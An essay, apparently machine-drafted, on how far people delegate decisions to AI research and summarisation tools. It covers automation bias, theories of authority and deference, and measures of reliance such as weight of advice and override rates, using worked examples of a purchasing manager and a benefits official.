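# How far people delegate decisions to AI advisory tools

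## What do AI research and summarisation tools hand to the person who decides?

An AI advisory tool is software that answers questions, researches a subject or summarises documents for a person who then decides or acts. Its output is an answer, report, summary or recommendation. Most of these tools now run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. Many also connect the model to a search engine. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both have a research function that searches for a while and returns a long report with links.

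According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the research function only reads from the apps a user connects to it and never writes to them. A person has to act, and may formally ignore everything the software produced. How much that freedom matters depends on what information reaches the person and what was left out.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a purchasing manager asks a research tool which of three suppliers is safest.

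"Safest" could mean least likely to go bankrupt, to leak data, to ship a defective part or to injure its workers, so the software has to search for something more specific. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, and it shows a proposed research plan that the user can edit before the search begins, so the manager can see much of how it interprets the word. However, if the plan covers finances and security certificates but not factory accidents, it will still look sensible, and she has to notice the gap from her own knowledge.

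The tool interprets the question again when it carries out the plan. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent (an agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop) that divides the question among subagents. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions, which led to problems a user would struggle to spot. When the instruction was to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

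In *Deep Research*, a survey of these systems, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish parallel planning, where the software writes all its sub-questions in a single pass, from sequential planning, where each round builds on the results of the last. If an early search result shows that supplier B changed owners in the spring, the software can follow that up under a sequential plan but not under a purely parallel one. By default, ChatGPT's research function covers the public web and any files the user uploads. The manager can also connect other apps or restrict the search to sites she names. She can check the settings to see which sources the search may use, but these may well exclude her own firm's complaint log, and they will exclude whatever a colleague remembers about supplier C. Anthropic writes that an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in Slack is "doomed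 from the start". The finished report may give no sign that the complaint log was left out.

The software selects pages to read from the search results. Anthropic's human testers noticed that its early agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. Adding rules about source quality to the agents' instructions helped. When the question is about suppliers, the equivalent risk is presumably that the software favours a supplier's own marketing. The manager can see fairly well what the software used, because ChatGPT's report includes a list of sources and an activity history. But the list leaves out pages the software passed over, and there is no record of pages that ranked too low to appear in the search results.

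Next the software compresses what it has found. Anthropic writes that "the essence of search is compression" and describes a system in which each subagent reads in its own working memory and sends only a condensed version to the lead agent. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which each reader gets a search query and a short description of the kind of information to look for. An aggregator merges the readers' notes and removes overlaps, and an orchestrator either issues new tasks or moves on to the writing. A reader told to find safety certificates may well skip a paragraph on the same page about a warehouse fire. This step probably loses the most information, and it is the step the manager sees least. She has the link to the page, but she would have to read the whole page to learn about the fire.

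Reading stops when the orchestrator rates the evidence as sufficient or reaches a fixed limit on computing resources. These are very different grounds for confidence, but the text that follows can look the same in either case.

Writing the report also involves choices. If two sources disagree about supplier A's accident record, the report can give one figure, both or neither. Calling a supplier the "safest" also requires weighing factors such as a strong balance sheet against two product recalls. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a guide for workplace users, contains a sample prompt close to the manager's request. The prompt is for a comparison of two vendors on capabilities, security and compliance, support terms and implementation risks, with a scorecard and a list of checks to run in a trial. It limits the security comparison to public documents, so that part of the scorecard compares what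 the vendors have published about their security, which may differ from how secure they are. If the scorecard gives one supplier 8 and another 6, those scores depend on weights, which the manager can ask for if she realises they were used.

In Anthropic's design, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report after the research loop has ended and finds places to attach links. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, each piece of evidence keeps an identifier as it passes from reader to aggregator to writer, and the writer turns the identifiers into a bibliography. The second arrangement seems sounder in principle because it records where a claim came from, while the first looks for a match afterwards, but neither description shows which works better. In both cases, the links are the part of the process a user can inspect most easily. A linked page may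 still not support the sentence that cites it, and OpenAI's guide tells users to "validate before relying".

Repeating the whole process can also give a different result. Anthropic reports that agents with identical starting points may take quite different paths, all valid, with one searching three sources and another ten. A manager who runs her request once cannot tell how much of the ranking depends on the path the agent took.

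### Answers, summaries, reports and recommendations

Some outputs skip some of these steps. A plain answer may come straight from what the model learned in training, leaving no list of pages to inspect. With a quick web search, which OpenAI recommends for quick facts, ChatGPT returns a short summary and some links.

A summary of supplied documents differs from a cited research report, for which the software chooses the documents as well as condensing them. If the manager uploads three audit reports and asks for a page on each, she has chosen the sources herself and still has the originals. The software can still leave out the warehouse fire, but she can find it by reading the originals.

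An explicit recommendation names an option to choose, such as supplier B. It can accompany any of the other forms, and the boundary between them is not sharp. A scorecard with supplier B at the top is effectively a recommendation to choose it, even if that is not stated.

Short cited answers are also easier to mark right or wrong than long reports. Shi and colleagues note that evaluators can test short answers by exact match, because the correct answer is found in a small number of sources. For long reports, they have to assess factual accuracy, citations, structure and coverage of the key points, and a report can do well on three of those and badly on the fourth.

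### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on the output, whereas trust is an attitude. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, but workload, time and self-confidence affect whether the person acts on it. A manager with an hour until her deadline may act on a report she distrusts. Another may trust the report completely but commission an audit because company rules require one. A survey of the two managers' trust would therefore predict their behaviour badly.

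Over-reliance is following output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Lee and See give examples of both from older machinery. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit. The remedy for both is what Lee and See call calibration, which means matching trust to what the system can do. They add that trust should also vary with the particular function, which they call specificity. The manager might reasonably accept a tool's list of certificates and still doubt its ranking.

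Verification here means comparing the output with something independent of it, such as the source text. Rereading the output or asking the same tool whether it is sure does not count.

### Automation bias and where the idea came from

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated suggestions and neglect contrary information. Researchers studied it and related problems decades before people could ask chatbots for business advice.

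Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the computer and take over when it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and that the skills needed for a takeover fade without practice. Her argument about checking is the one that best fits the manager's position. A firm installs the computer because it can consider more factors than a person can, and do so faster. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". Bainbridge called this an impossible task. An operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its steps to find the source of the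 disagreement unless designers make it work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier made automation bias measurable. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka separates two errors. People make a commission error when they follow an automated prompt without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. If the research report lists supplier B's lapsed certificate as valid and the manager signs on that basis without checking, she makes a commission error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, as the manager does if the report leaves out the warehouse fire and she never thinks to ask about fires.

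In Skitka's experiment, 80 undergraduates ran a simple flight simulation, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aid also gave six directives that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of these, and 23 per cent followed all six. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

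Participants with the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. But the aid also introduced a new kind of error, which is part of what makes the subject difficult. A person who judges a tool by its usual results will correctly conclude that it helps.

Skitka then investigated why people follow bad prompts. She gave participants written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant in which an automated system and the gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each source was. When participants could see both sources, the general preference for automation disappeared, although in the car and reactor scenarios they leaned towards whichever source recommended taking action. Skitka's interpretation is that people fail to look for contrary evidence but do not discount it once they have it. This is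 only suggestive, because choosing on paper is easier than choosing while operating a joystick. If she is right, though, a cited report is badly arranged for its reader, because the conclusion is on the page while the evidence against it is behind a link or on a page the software never retrieved.

Parasuraman and Riley defined the field's terms in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it, often because of false alarms. They used "abuse" only for designers and managers who automate a function without regard for the effects on the people left working with it. An employer that halved its purchasing team's time because "the tool does the research now" might be an example.

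### What changes with language models

Skitka's aid dealt with three types of event, and anyone could calculate that it was 94 per cent reliable, both in announcing events and in the directives it gave. A general research tool has no single reliability figure, because it will write on request about subjects as different as supplier safety, tax law and knee surgery. A user who gets good results on one subject learns little about how reliable the tool will be on the next, so the specific trust that Lee and See recommend is hard to build.

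Unlike instruments, these tools also write in an even tone that can make errors and weak evidence hard to spot. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a language model's false sentence about supplier B can be as grammatical and polished as a true one, and a paragraph based on five audits can read like one based on a single press release. Language models are prone to hallucination, meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact, and Shi and colleagues note that this is a particular problem with open-ended questions. Models can express doubt when asked. The sample prompts in OpenAI's workplace guide tell the tool to point out weak or conflicting evidence, separate evidence from hypotheses, and note which claims the user should verify with vendors. These prompts suggest, but do not prove, that users cannot count on getting these things by default.

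The wording of advice may matter in its own right. Lee and See cite experiments in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed more to dominant users, while more tentative software appealed more to submissive ones. This was a minor design question in a cockpit, but nearly everything a user receives from a language model is wording, and the firmness of a sentence may not match the strength of the evidence behind it.

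Omission errors are even harder to deal with. Skitka could count them because she knew which gauge had gone into the red, and her participants had that gauge on the same screen as the aid. The manager has no similar indicator for warehouse fires, so unless the fire comes to light some other way, neither she nor anyone studying her decision will record an error.

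## When does taking advice become delegating the decision?

The purchasing manager has the formal power to choose a supplier, and a research report cannot change that. But if the report leaves out the warehouse fire and she knows nothing else about supplier B, the report may determine her choice. Delegation in effect means that a person keeps the formal power to decide but the tool's output determines the decision. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have all described such arrangements, and they draw the line between advice and delegation in different places.

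### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In companies, different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects that the divisions propose.

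In their model, a principal (a boss) and an agent (a subordinate) face at least three possible projects that look identical at first. Both investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. Either one who doesn't learn all the payoffs learns nothing. If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best and doesn't need the agent. If only the agent learns them, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because some projects are bad enough that she would rather not pick one blind. If neither learns them, they do nothing.

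The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, even though the principal always has the right to overrule the agent. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, that probability is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The principal makes her own choice in 20 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 8 per cent neither knows enough to act.

It is sensible for her to accept the agent's proposals. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB. If α is 0.5, this is 0.2B + 0.36B = 0.56B, compared with 0.2B without an agent.

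The principal's marginal benefit from raising E is (1 − αe)B, which falls from 0.75B when α and e are both 0.5 to 0.19B when both are 0.9. So the better informed the agent is, and the closer his aims are to hers, the less reason she has to investigate for herself. A rise in e therefore increases his real authority both directly and by lowering E. If research tools work in the same way, a good one will determine more of its user's decisions than a poor one, even if the user makes no mistake. Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal loses control when she has too many subordinates to supervise, and is more likely to rubber-stamp a proposal when the decision is urgent.

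The rate at which the principal accepts proposals does not measure how much she has delegated. Suppose only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that she and the agent prefer the same one. An informed principal then also adopts the agent's project when their preferences coincide, which happens with probability E × e × α. With E and e as before, the agent makes 90 proposals in 100 decisions. The principal adopts 81 of them (90 per cent) if α is 0.5, and about 88 (98 per cent) if α is 0.9. The agent's real authority is 0.72 in both cases.

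Some of these assumptions fit AI tools badly. An agent in the model knows either everything relevant or nothing, and when he knows nothing he admits it, because a bad project would hurt him too. A bad project does not hurt a language model, which can produce a fluent recommendation whether or not it has found anything useful. Suppose a tool makes a recommendation even in the 10 per cent of cases where it has found nothing useful, and an uninformed user cannot tell which recommendations these are. The tool's recommendations then settle 80 per cent of decisions instead of 72, and one in ten of those recommendations has no basis.

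Agents in the model also work harder when they expect to get their way, which gives the principal a reason to supervise them less. Checking a tool's output does not make the output worse, so this reason does not apply to tools. An agent's private interest, such as an easier job or a better career, corresponds only roughly to whatever the developer trained or instructed the tool to favour.

The model fits worst in how it treats what the principal knows. It starts from a fixed list of projects, and nobody has to decide what goes on it. Aghion and Tirole allow for a principal who begins from the agent's report, but she still ends up knowing either everything or nothing. The purchasing manager learns about her suppliers mostly from the tool's report, so she may consider herself informed when she has seen only what the tool selected.

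One of the paper's footnotes suggests how an uninformed principal can keep some control. If one of the plausible projects would lose money and the agent can prove which one, the principal can refuse to sign until he does. The nearest equivalent in a research tool is a link to the cited passage, provided the user reads it and it supports the claim.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

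In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal defers because she knows nothing. Philosophers have mostly discussed someone who has her own evidence and must decide what to do with it when an authority gives an opinion.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, from his earlier book *The Morality of Freedom*, is known as the normal justification thesis. As *Can Raz’s Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes it, the normal way to establish authority over someone is to show that he will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A directive from such an authority is a pre-emptive reason, which means that it replaces the person's other reasons instead of being weighed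 against them.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's main argument from track records for letting an adviser's judgement pre-empt one's own. Suppose an official would judge 70 of 100 benefit claims correctly on her own, an adviser would judge 90 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 66 claims and disagree on 34, and the adviser is right about 27 of those 34. If the official always defers, she gets 90 claims right. If she gives the adviser's view some extra weight but still follows her own judgement in half of the disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which half, she gets 80 right. Raz concludes that, if she has no other relevant information, she can match the adviser's accuracy only by letting his judgement pre-empt hers altogether.

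Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption from action to belief, arguing that if I judge someone more likely than I am to be right about a question, that person's word should replace my own reasons for and against. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) explains that the replaced reasons still count for other beliefs, because pre-emption covers only the questions on which the other person is an authority. An official who treated a tool as an authority on whether claimants qualify would set aside her own impression that a claimant can barely see when deciding whether he qualifies, but she could still use that impression to decide to write to him in large print. It is much harder to say which questions a general-purpose tool is an authority on.

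The fact that someone would do better by obeying may also be the wrong kind of reason for authority, as Darwall argued against Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011). A tool's accuracy can give an official a good reason to follow it without giving the tool, or the company that sells it, any right to her obedience.

Lackey rejects pre-emption for belief entirely. Her strongest objection concerns absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and she answers that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice seems absurd only because of what else the patient knows about pills, which is the evidence that pre-emption sets aside. A patient who keeps checking whether the physician still deserves authority is still weighing evidence.

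Lackey also disputes the argument from track records. Always following an adviser does not require pre-emption, since a person could keep all her own reasons and give the adviser's word so much weight that it always outweighs them. The official can also do better than always following if she defers except when she knows the adviser is wrong, which requires evidence of her own. If she can recognise three of the seven claims on which he is wrong and she is right, she gets 93 claims right instead of 90.

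Lackey instead models the expert on the expert witness, an adviser whose word is one piece of evidence among others. Nobody tells jurors that an expert's testimony is binding, and if it were, the jurors would be largely unnecessary. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends the authority view against her criticisms, and Hexsel defends a limited version of pre-emption that lets people rationally disagree with authorities in a narrow range of cases. Lackey seems right about the absurd advice, and by allowing these exceptions, Hexsel already concedes that people sometimes need reasons of their own.

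Lackey's account is harder to satisfy with an AI tool than in a courtroom, because jurors often hear experts from both sides while a user typically gets one report. She suggests that people who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can still judge who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. A language model can appear to do these things well even when it is wrong. Lackey also requires experts to be reliable, but a layperson cannot see whether they are.

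Lackey also describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is that a competent colleague told her so. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda may know that it is, but she has not seen the reasons for it and cannot answer the patient's questions. Lackey thinks this makes it improper for Matilda to assert the diagnosis outright. An official who refuses a claim only because a tool recommended it, and cannot explain the reasons to the claimant, is in much the same position.

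### Offloading a task and surrendering judgement

While Lackey's account concerns what people ought to do with advice, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examines what they actually do with it. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning that an AI system carries out outside the brain, and describe several routes from a question to an answer.

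In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a particular task and goes on reasoning with the result. For example, an official might ask a tool to add up the hours of care in a claimant's records, then consider for herself whether the total meets the rule. In cognitive surrender, she asks the tool whether the claimant qualifies, has at most a brief intuition of her own, and adopts the answer without checking it. She may come to think of the reasoning as hers. Shaw and Nave also list a route called autopilot, in which she does not engage with the question at all, and mixed routes, such as checking an answer before adopting it.

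They regard surrender as broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors. They think surrender is more likely under time pressure or when the person knows little about the subject. They do not consider it inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, it can be rational for a principal to defer to a better-informed agent.

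The distinction between taking advice and delegating a decision is clear in principle but hard to observe. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people's accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy of a chatbot that gave a short rationale with each answer. Someone who thought carefully about a bad rationale and found it convincing would have much the same effect on the accuracy figures as someone who accepted the answer without thinking.

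*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) objects that cognitive surrender is just epistemic deference, the familiar practice of taking someone's word. Patients accept diagnoses they do not understand, and people accept a confident colleague's plan when they have no time to think it through. The paper predicts that a confident human adviser giving the same answers as Shaw and Nave's chatbot would produce the same results. This is plausible, but it is only a prediction. The paper later cites Glickman and Sharot's finding that AI systems amplified people's biases more than other people did, and treats it as a sign that something other than ordinary deference is going on. That fits poorly with the claim that AI changes only the scale of an old phenomenon.

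Ganapini and colleagues also object that Shaw and Nave's theory of surrender describes a person who has a problem, decides to consult a chatbot and gets an answer. They argue that software increasingly filters and ranks information before anyone consults it. They call this the automation of relevance judgement, meaning that an algorithm determines which information deserves attention, and give Google's AI Overviews as an example. People still put questions to research and summarisation tools, so Shaw and Nave's description still applies to them. But these tools also filter and rank information between the question and the answer, which the theory barely addresses.

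Their remaining objection is that people cannot surrender to part of their own mind, so an AI system they surrender to should not count as a third mental system. This may be a good reason to drop the name "System 3", but it does not affect the difference between offloading and surrender.

The "System 0" theory holds that AI becomes part of a person's thinking before either intuition or deliberation begins, and can introduce its developers' aims. As evidence, its proponents cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI system and kept reproducing its bias after losing access to it. If that happens outside the laboratory, a tool may influence decisions people make without consulting it. However, the theory requires habitual use and close integration, and an official who opens a summary once a week probably meets neither condition.

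### Five parts of a decision

A person can hand over at least five parts of a decision separately: framing the question, finding evidence, selecting from it, weighing it and choosing. Much of the disagreement about when advice becomes delegation comes from looking at different parts. Aghion and Tirole take the options as given and look at who chooses. Raz and Lackey disagree about weighing. Shaw and Nave describe people who stop weighing and adopt a finished answer, while Ganapini and colleagues focus mostly on selection.

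Suppose a benefit goes to people who, on most days, cannot walk 200 metres without stopping. A woman with arthritis applies, and her file is sixty pages long. It includes her eight-week diary, which records that she could not reach the end of her street on about four days in seven, and a letter from her doctor, who writes that bad days are common with her condition. It also includes a report by a physiotherapist, who watched her walk 250 metres one morning, and a letter from a former employer, who recalls that she was on her feet all day until the spring.

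An official could decide the claim from the full file, from a tool's one-page summary or from a bare recommendation.

| Part of the decision | Full file | Summary only | Recommendation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Official | Official and tool | Mostly tool |
| Finding evidence | Claimant and others | Claimant and others | Claimant and others |
| Selecting evidence | Official | Tool | Tool |
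| Weighing evidence | Official | Official, within the tool's selection | Tool |
| Choosing | Official | Official | Official, in form |

Even with the full file, the official depends on other people to find the evidence, so she could never have kept all five parts to herself. But she does decide what in the file matters. Suppose she gives the diary 3 points and the doctor's letter 1 point in favour of the claim, and the physiotherapist's report 2 points and the employer's letter 1 point against it. The total is 1 point in favour, so she awards the benefit.

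Now suppose the official has only the summary, and it leaves out the diary. The tool might do this because the pages are handwritten, or because someone asked it whether the claimant can walk 200 metres and forgot to add "on most days". Without those words, one walk of 250 metres seems to answer the question, and a record of bad days looks like background. The official gives the remaining documents the same weights as before, but the total is now two points against the claim, so she refuses it.

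An AI summary can settle a case even if it is accurate and recommends nothing. Suppose an official refuses a benefit claim after reading a summary that includes the employer's evidence but leaves out the claimant's diary. She read it carefully, applied the correct rule and judged for herself how much weight each document deserved. But her conclusion depended on the evidence she saw, and the tool selected that evidence. An equally short and accurate summary could have included the diary instead of the employer's evidence, and she would then have awarded the benefit.

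This is hard to detect using any of the main accounts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the official would probably count herself as an informed principal who made her own choice. By Lackey's standard, she weighed what she had and let nothing pre-empt her judgement, although she had very little basis for assessing the summary itself. Shaw and Nave would presumably call it offloading, since she handed over the reading and then deliberated. Only Ganapini and colleagues' point about relevance describes what happened, and that point does not depend on their larger claim that the tool has become part of her mind.

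A summary does not always determine the decision. If the diary, the doctor, the physiotherapist and the employer all supported the same conclusion, any honest summary would lead to the same decision, and the official would have delegated little more than the reading. Replacing the tool's summary with an equally defensible one and checking whether the decision changes shows whether the summary was decisive. The same test works for the other parts of the decision. If a slightly different but reasonable wording of the question would reverse the outcome, the framing was decisive.

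The official delegates more of the decision when the tool recommends refusing the claim and attaches nothing. She has no evidence of her own, so E is close to zero, and she can only accept the recommendation or reject it on a hunch. But she can at least see that the tool has reached a conclusion, and can question it. If the recommendation comes with the full file and she reads it before deciding, she may find the diary and overrule the tool. She would then have delegated less than she did with the summary, even though the summary didn't include a recommendation.

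The official who sees only the summary has no such prompt. Without the diary, a claim that was borderline on the full file looks like a fairly clear refusal, so she is unlikely to pick it for a second look.

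## How can reliance be measured?

Asking people how much they rely on a tool is easy, but their answers are a weak guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions with an AI system's advice and rated their own reliance on it. The correlation between their ratings and how often they followed the advice was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Their reported trust differed so much from their behaviour that Schmitt's team coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

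Researchers can instead look at the decisions themselves, but a decision that matches the advice may be one the person would have made anyway.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists measure reliance with judge-advisor experiments, in which a person (the judge) makes a first estimate, sees an estimate from an advisor, which can be a person or a program, and then makes a final estimate. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, for example, participants rated the trustworthiness of a face from 0 to 100. They then saw their rating beside advice from an unnamed source and could revise their answer. The advice was actually the average rating from 199 earlier participants.

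The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the purchasing manager expects a delivery to take 40 days, a tool forecasts 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 days towards the advice, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had adopted the forecast.

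*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39 per cent of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. The paper compares this with 0.5, which would give both estimates equal weight, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. People moved 48 per cent of the way when the adviser's description suggested high quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 32 per cent when it suggested poor quality. The accuracy of the advice had no separate effect once the analysis allowed for other factors.

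The benchmark of 0.5 makes most sense when both estimates are about equally good. A manager who knows nothing about shipping should probably give a good forecast much more weight. If the delivery then takes 42 days, her weight of 0.75 will have made her estimate worse, but the weight is the same whatever happens because it measures how much the advice influenced her. Researchers need the true answer to judge whether the advice deserved that much influence.

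Researchers also have to decide how to handle some awkward cases when they calculate it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, and *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded 2.33 per cent of answers for this reason. If the person overshoots the advice, the result is above 1, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* counts as 1, in line with common practice. If the manager distrusts the tool so much that she lowers her estimate from 40 days to 35, the result is −0.25, which researchers typically record as 0. Bailey and colleagues point out that this treats moving away from advice as ignoring it, and biases the average upwards.

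An average can also hide how people used the advice. Love and colleagues note that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70 per cent of the time and adopts it completely the other 30 per cent. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that people most often compromised between the advice and their own estimate, and fairly rarely adopted the advice completely. But the pattern varied a lot, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A manager who adopts three forecasts in ten unchanged has delegated those three estimates, whereas one who always moves 30 per cent of the way towards the forecast still contributes to all ten.

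Asking for a first estimate may also make people rely less on the advice that follows. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring, or staying too close to the number they started with, as one possible reason people give advice too little weight. If so, a manager who has just typed "40" may resist a forecast she would have accepted if she had opened the tool first, and the experiment would underestimate her everyday reliance.

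The weight of advice also requires the answer to be a number. The manager can move three quarters of the way from 40 days to 60, but can't move part of the way from supplier B to supplier C.

### Why an override rate reveals little

When people choose between options, overrides are the easiest thing to count. An override is a final decision that differs from the tool's recommendation. Organisations that report how often staff overrule a tool usually give this figure, but very different behaviour can produce the same number.

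Suppose an office decides 100 benefit claims, each with a yes or a no. The tool is right on 90 of them. Two officials, Ana and Ben, would each be right on 80 without it, and their errors are independent of the tool's. Comparing either official with the tool, both would be right on 72 claims, only the tool on 18, only the official on 8, and neither on 2. When both are wrong on a yes/no question, they give the same answer, so the official and the tool disagree on 18 + 8 = 26 claims.

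Ana and Ben each override the tool three times and follow it otherwise, so the office records a 3 per cent override rate for both. Ana's overrides are all on claims where the tool is wrong, and she gets 93 right. Ben overrides it on three claims where it is right and gets 87, fewer than if he had accepted every recommendation.

That rate also overstates the tool's influence. Ana and Ben agreed with it on 97 claims, but they would have agreed on 74 without seeing its recommendations. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore reports both an agreement fraction and a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. For Ana and Ben, the agreement fraction is 97 out of 100 and the switch fraction is 23 out of 26, or 88 per cent.

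The range of possible results is wider when the tool is less accurate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that is right 66.7 per cent of the time and that people follow 66.7 per cent of the time. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3 to 100 per cent, depending on which recommendations they reject.

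It also matters how much Ana's errors overlap with the tool's. If she were wrong about all ten of the claims the tool got wrong, she would disagree with it about only ten claims, and the tool would be right about all of them, so any override would be a mistake. An office can't tell from its override rate which of these situations it is in. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight either. It recommends reviewing individual cases and recording the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews.

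### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ratios that would distinguish Ana from Ben. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when she started wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

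Ana switched to the tool's answer in all 18 cases where only the tool was right, and kept her own in 3 of the 8 where only she was right, so her ratios are 1 and 0.38. Ben's ratios are 0.83 (15 of 18) and 0. Both ratios leave out cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on their own judgment.

To test the ratios, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants classified each of 16 reviews alone, saw the software's verdict and could then change their answer. The software was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half its verdicts were wrong. Participants who saw only the verdict switched to right advice 29.59 per cent of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.87 per cent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the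 second figure as a sign that people could usually recognise wrong advice.

That seems too generous. Participants resisted wrong advice 71.87 per cent of the time, so they gave in to it 28.13 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they switched to right advice. They seem mostly to have kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5 to 53.9 per cent. Another group, who were shown which words had influenced the software's verdict, switched to right advice 38.87 per cent of the time and gave in to wrong advice 30.55 per cent of the time, so they showed at least some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

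In yes/no tasks, adding the two ratios is a quick way to check whether a person switches more readily when the advice is right than when it is wrong. They do only if the total is above 1. The total is 1 for someone who ignores all advice (0 and 1), someone who always follows it (1 and 0), and someone who switches at random in 30 per cent of disagreements (about 0.3 and 0.7).

Researchers use inconsistent terms for reliance. A table in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) shows that switching from a wrong initial answer to correct advice is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Over-reliance may therefore refer to different behaviors in different papers.

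### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

Ben's results show a contradiction in the usual way of diagnosing reliance. He does worse than the tool alone, which suggests he should follow it more, but in 10 of his 13 errors he followed wrong advice, which suggests he should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this kind of contradiction in published experiments and proposed a measure that separates how often people follow a tool from how well they choose when to follow it.

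They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the tool's answer when it differs from her own. For Ana and Ben, this is 23/26, or 88 per cent. They then calculate two reference scores. The baseline is the score from always following the tool or always following the person, whichever is higher. Here it is 90 right decisions. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. If the files contain enough information to show who is right in every disagreement, the benchmark is 98, because the person and the tool are both wrong on only two claims.

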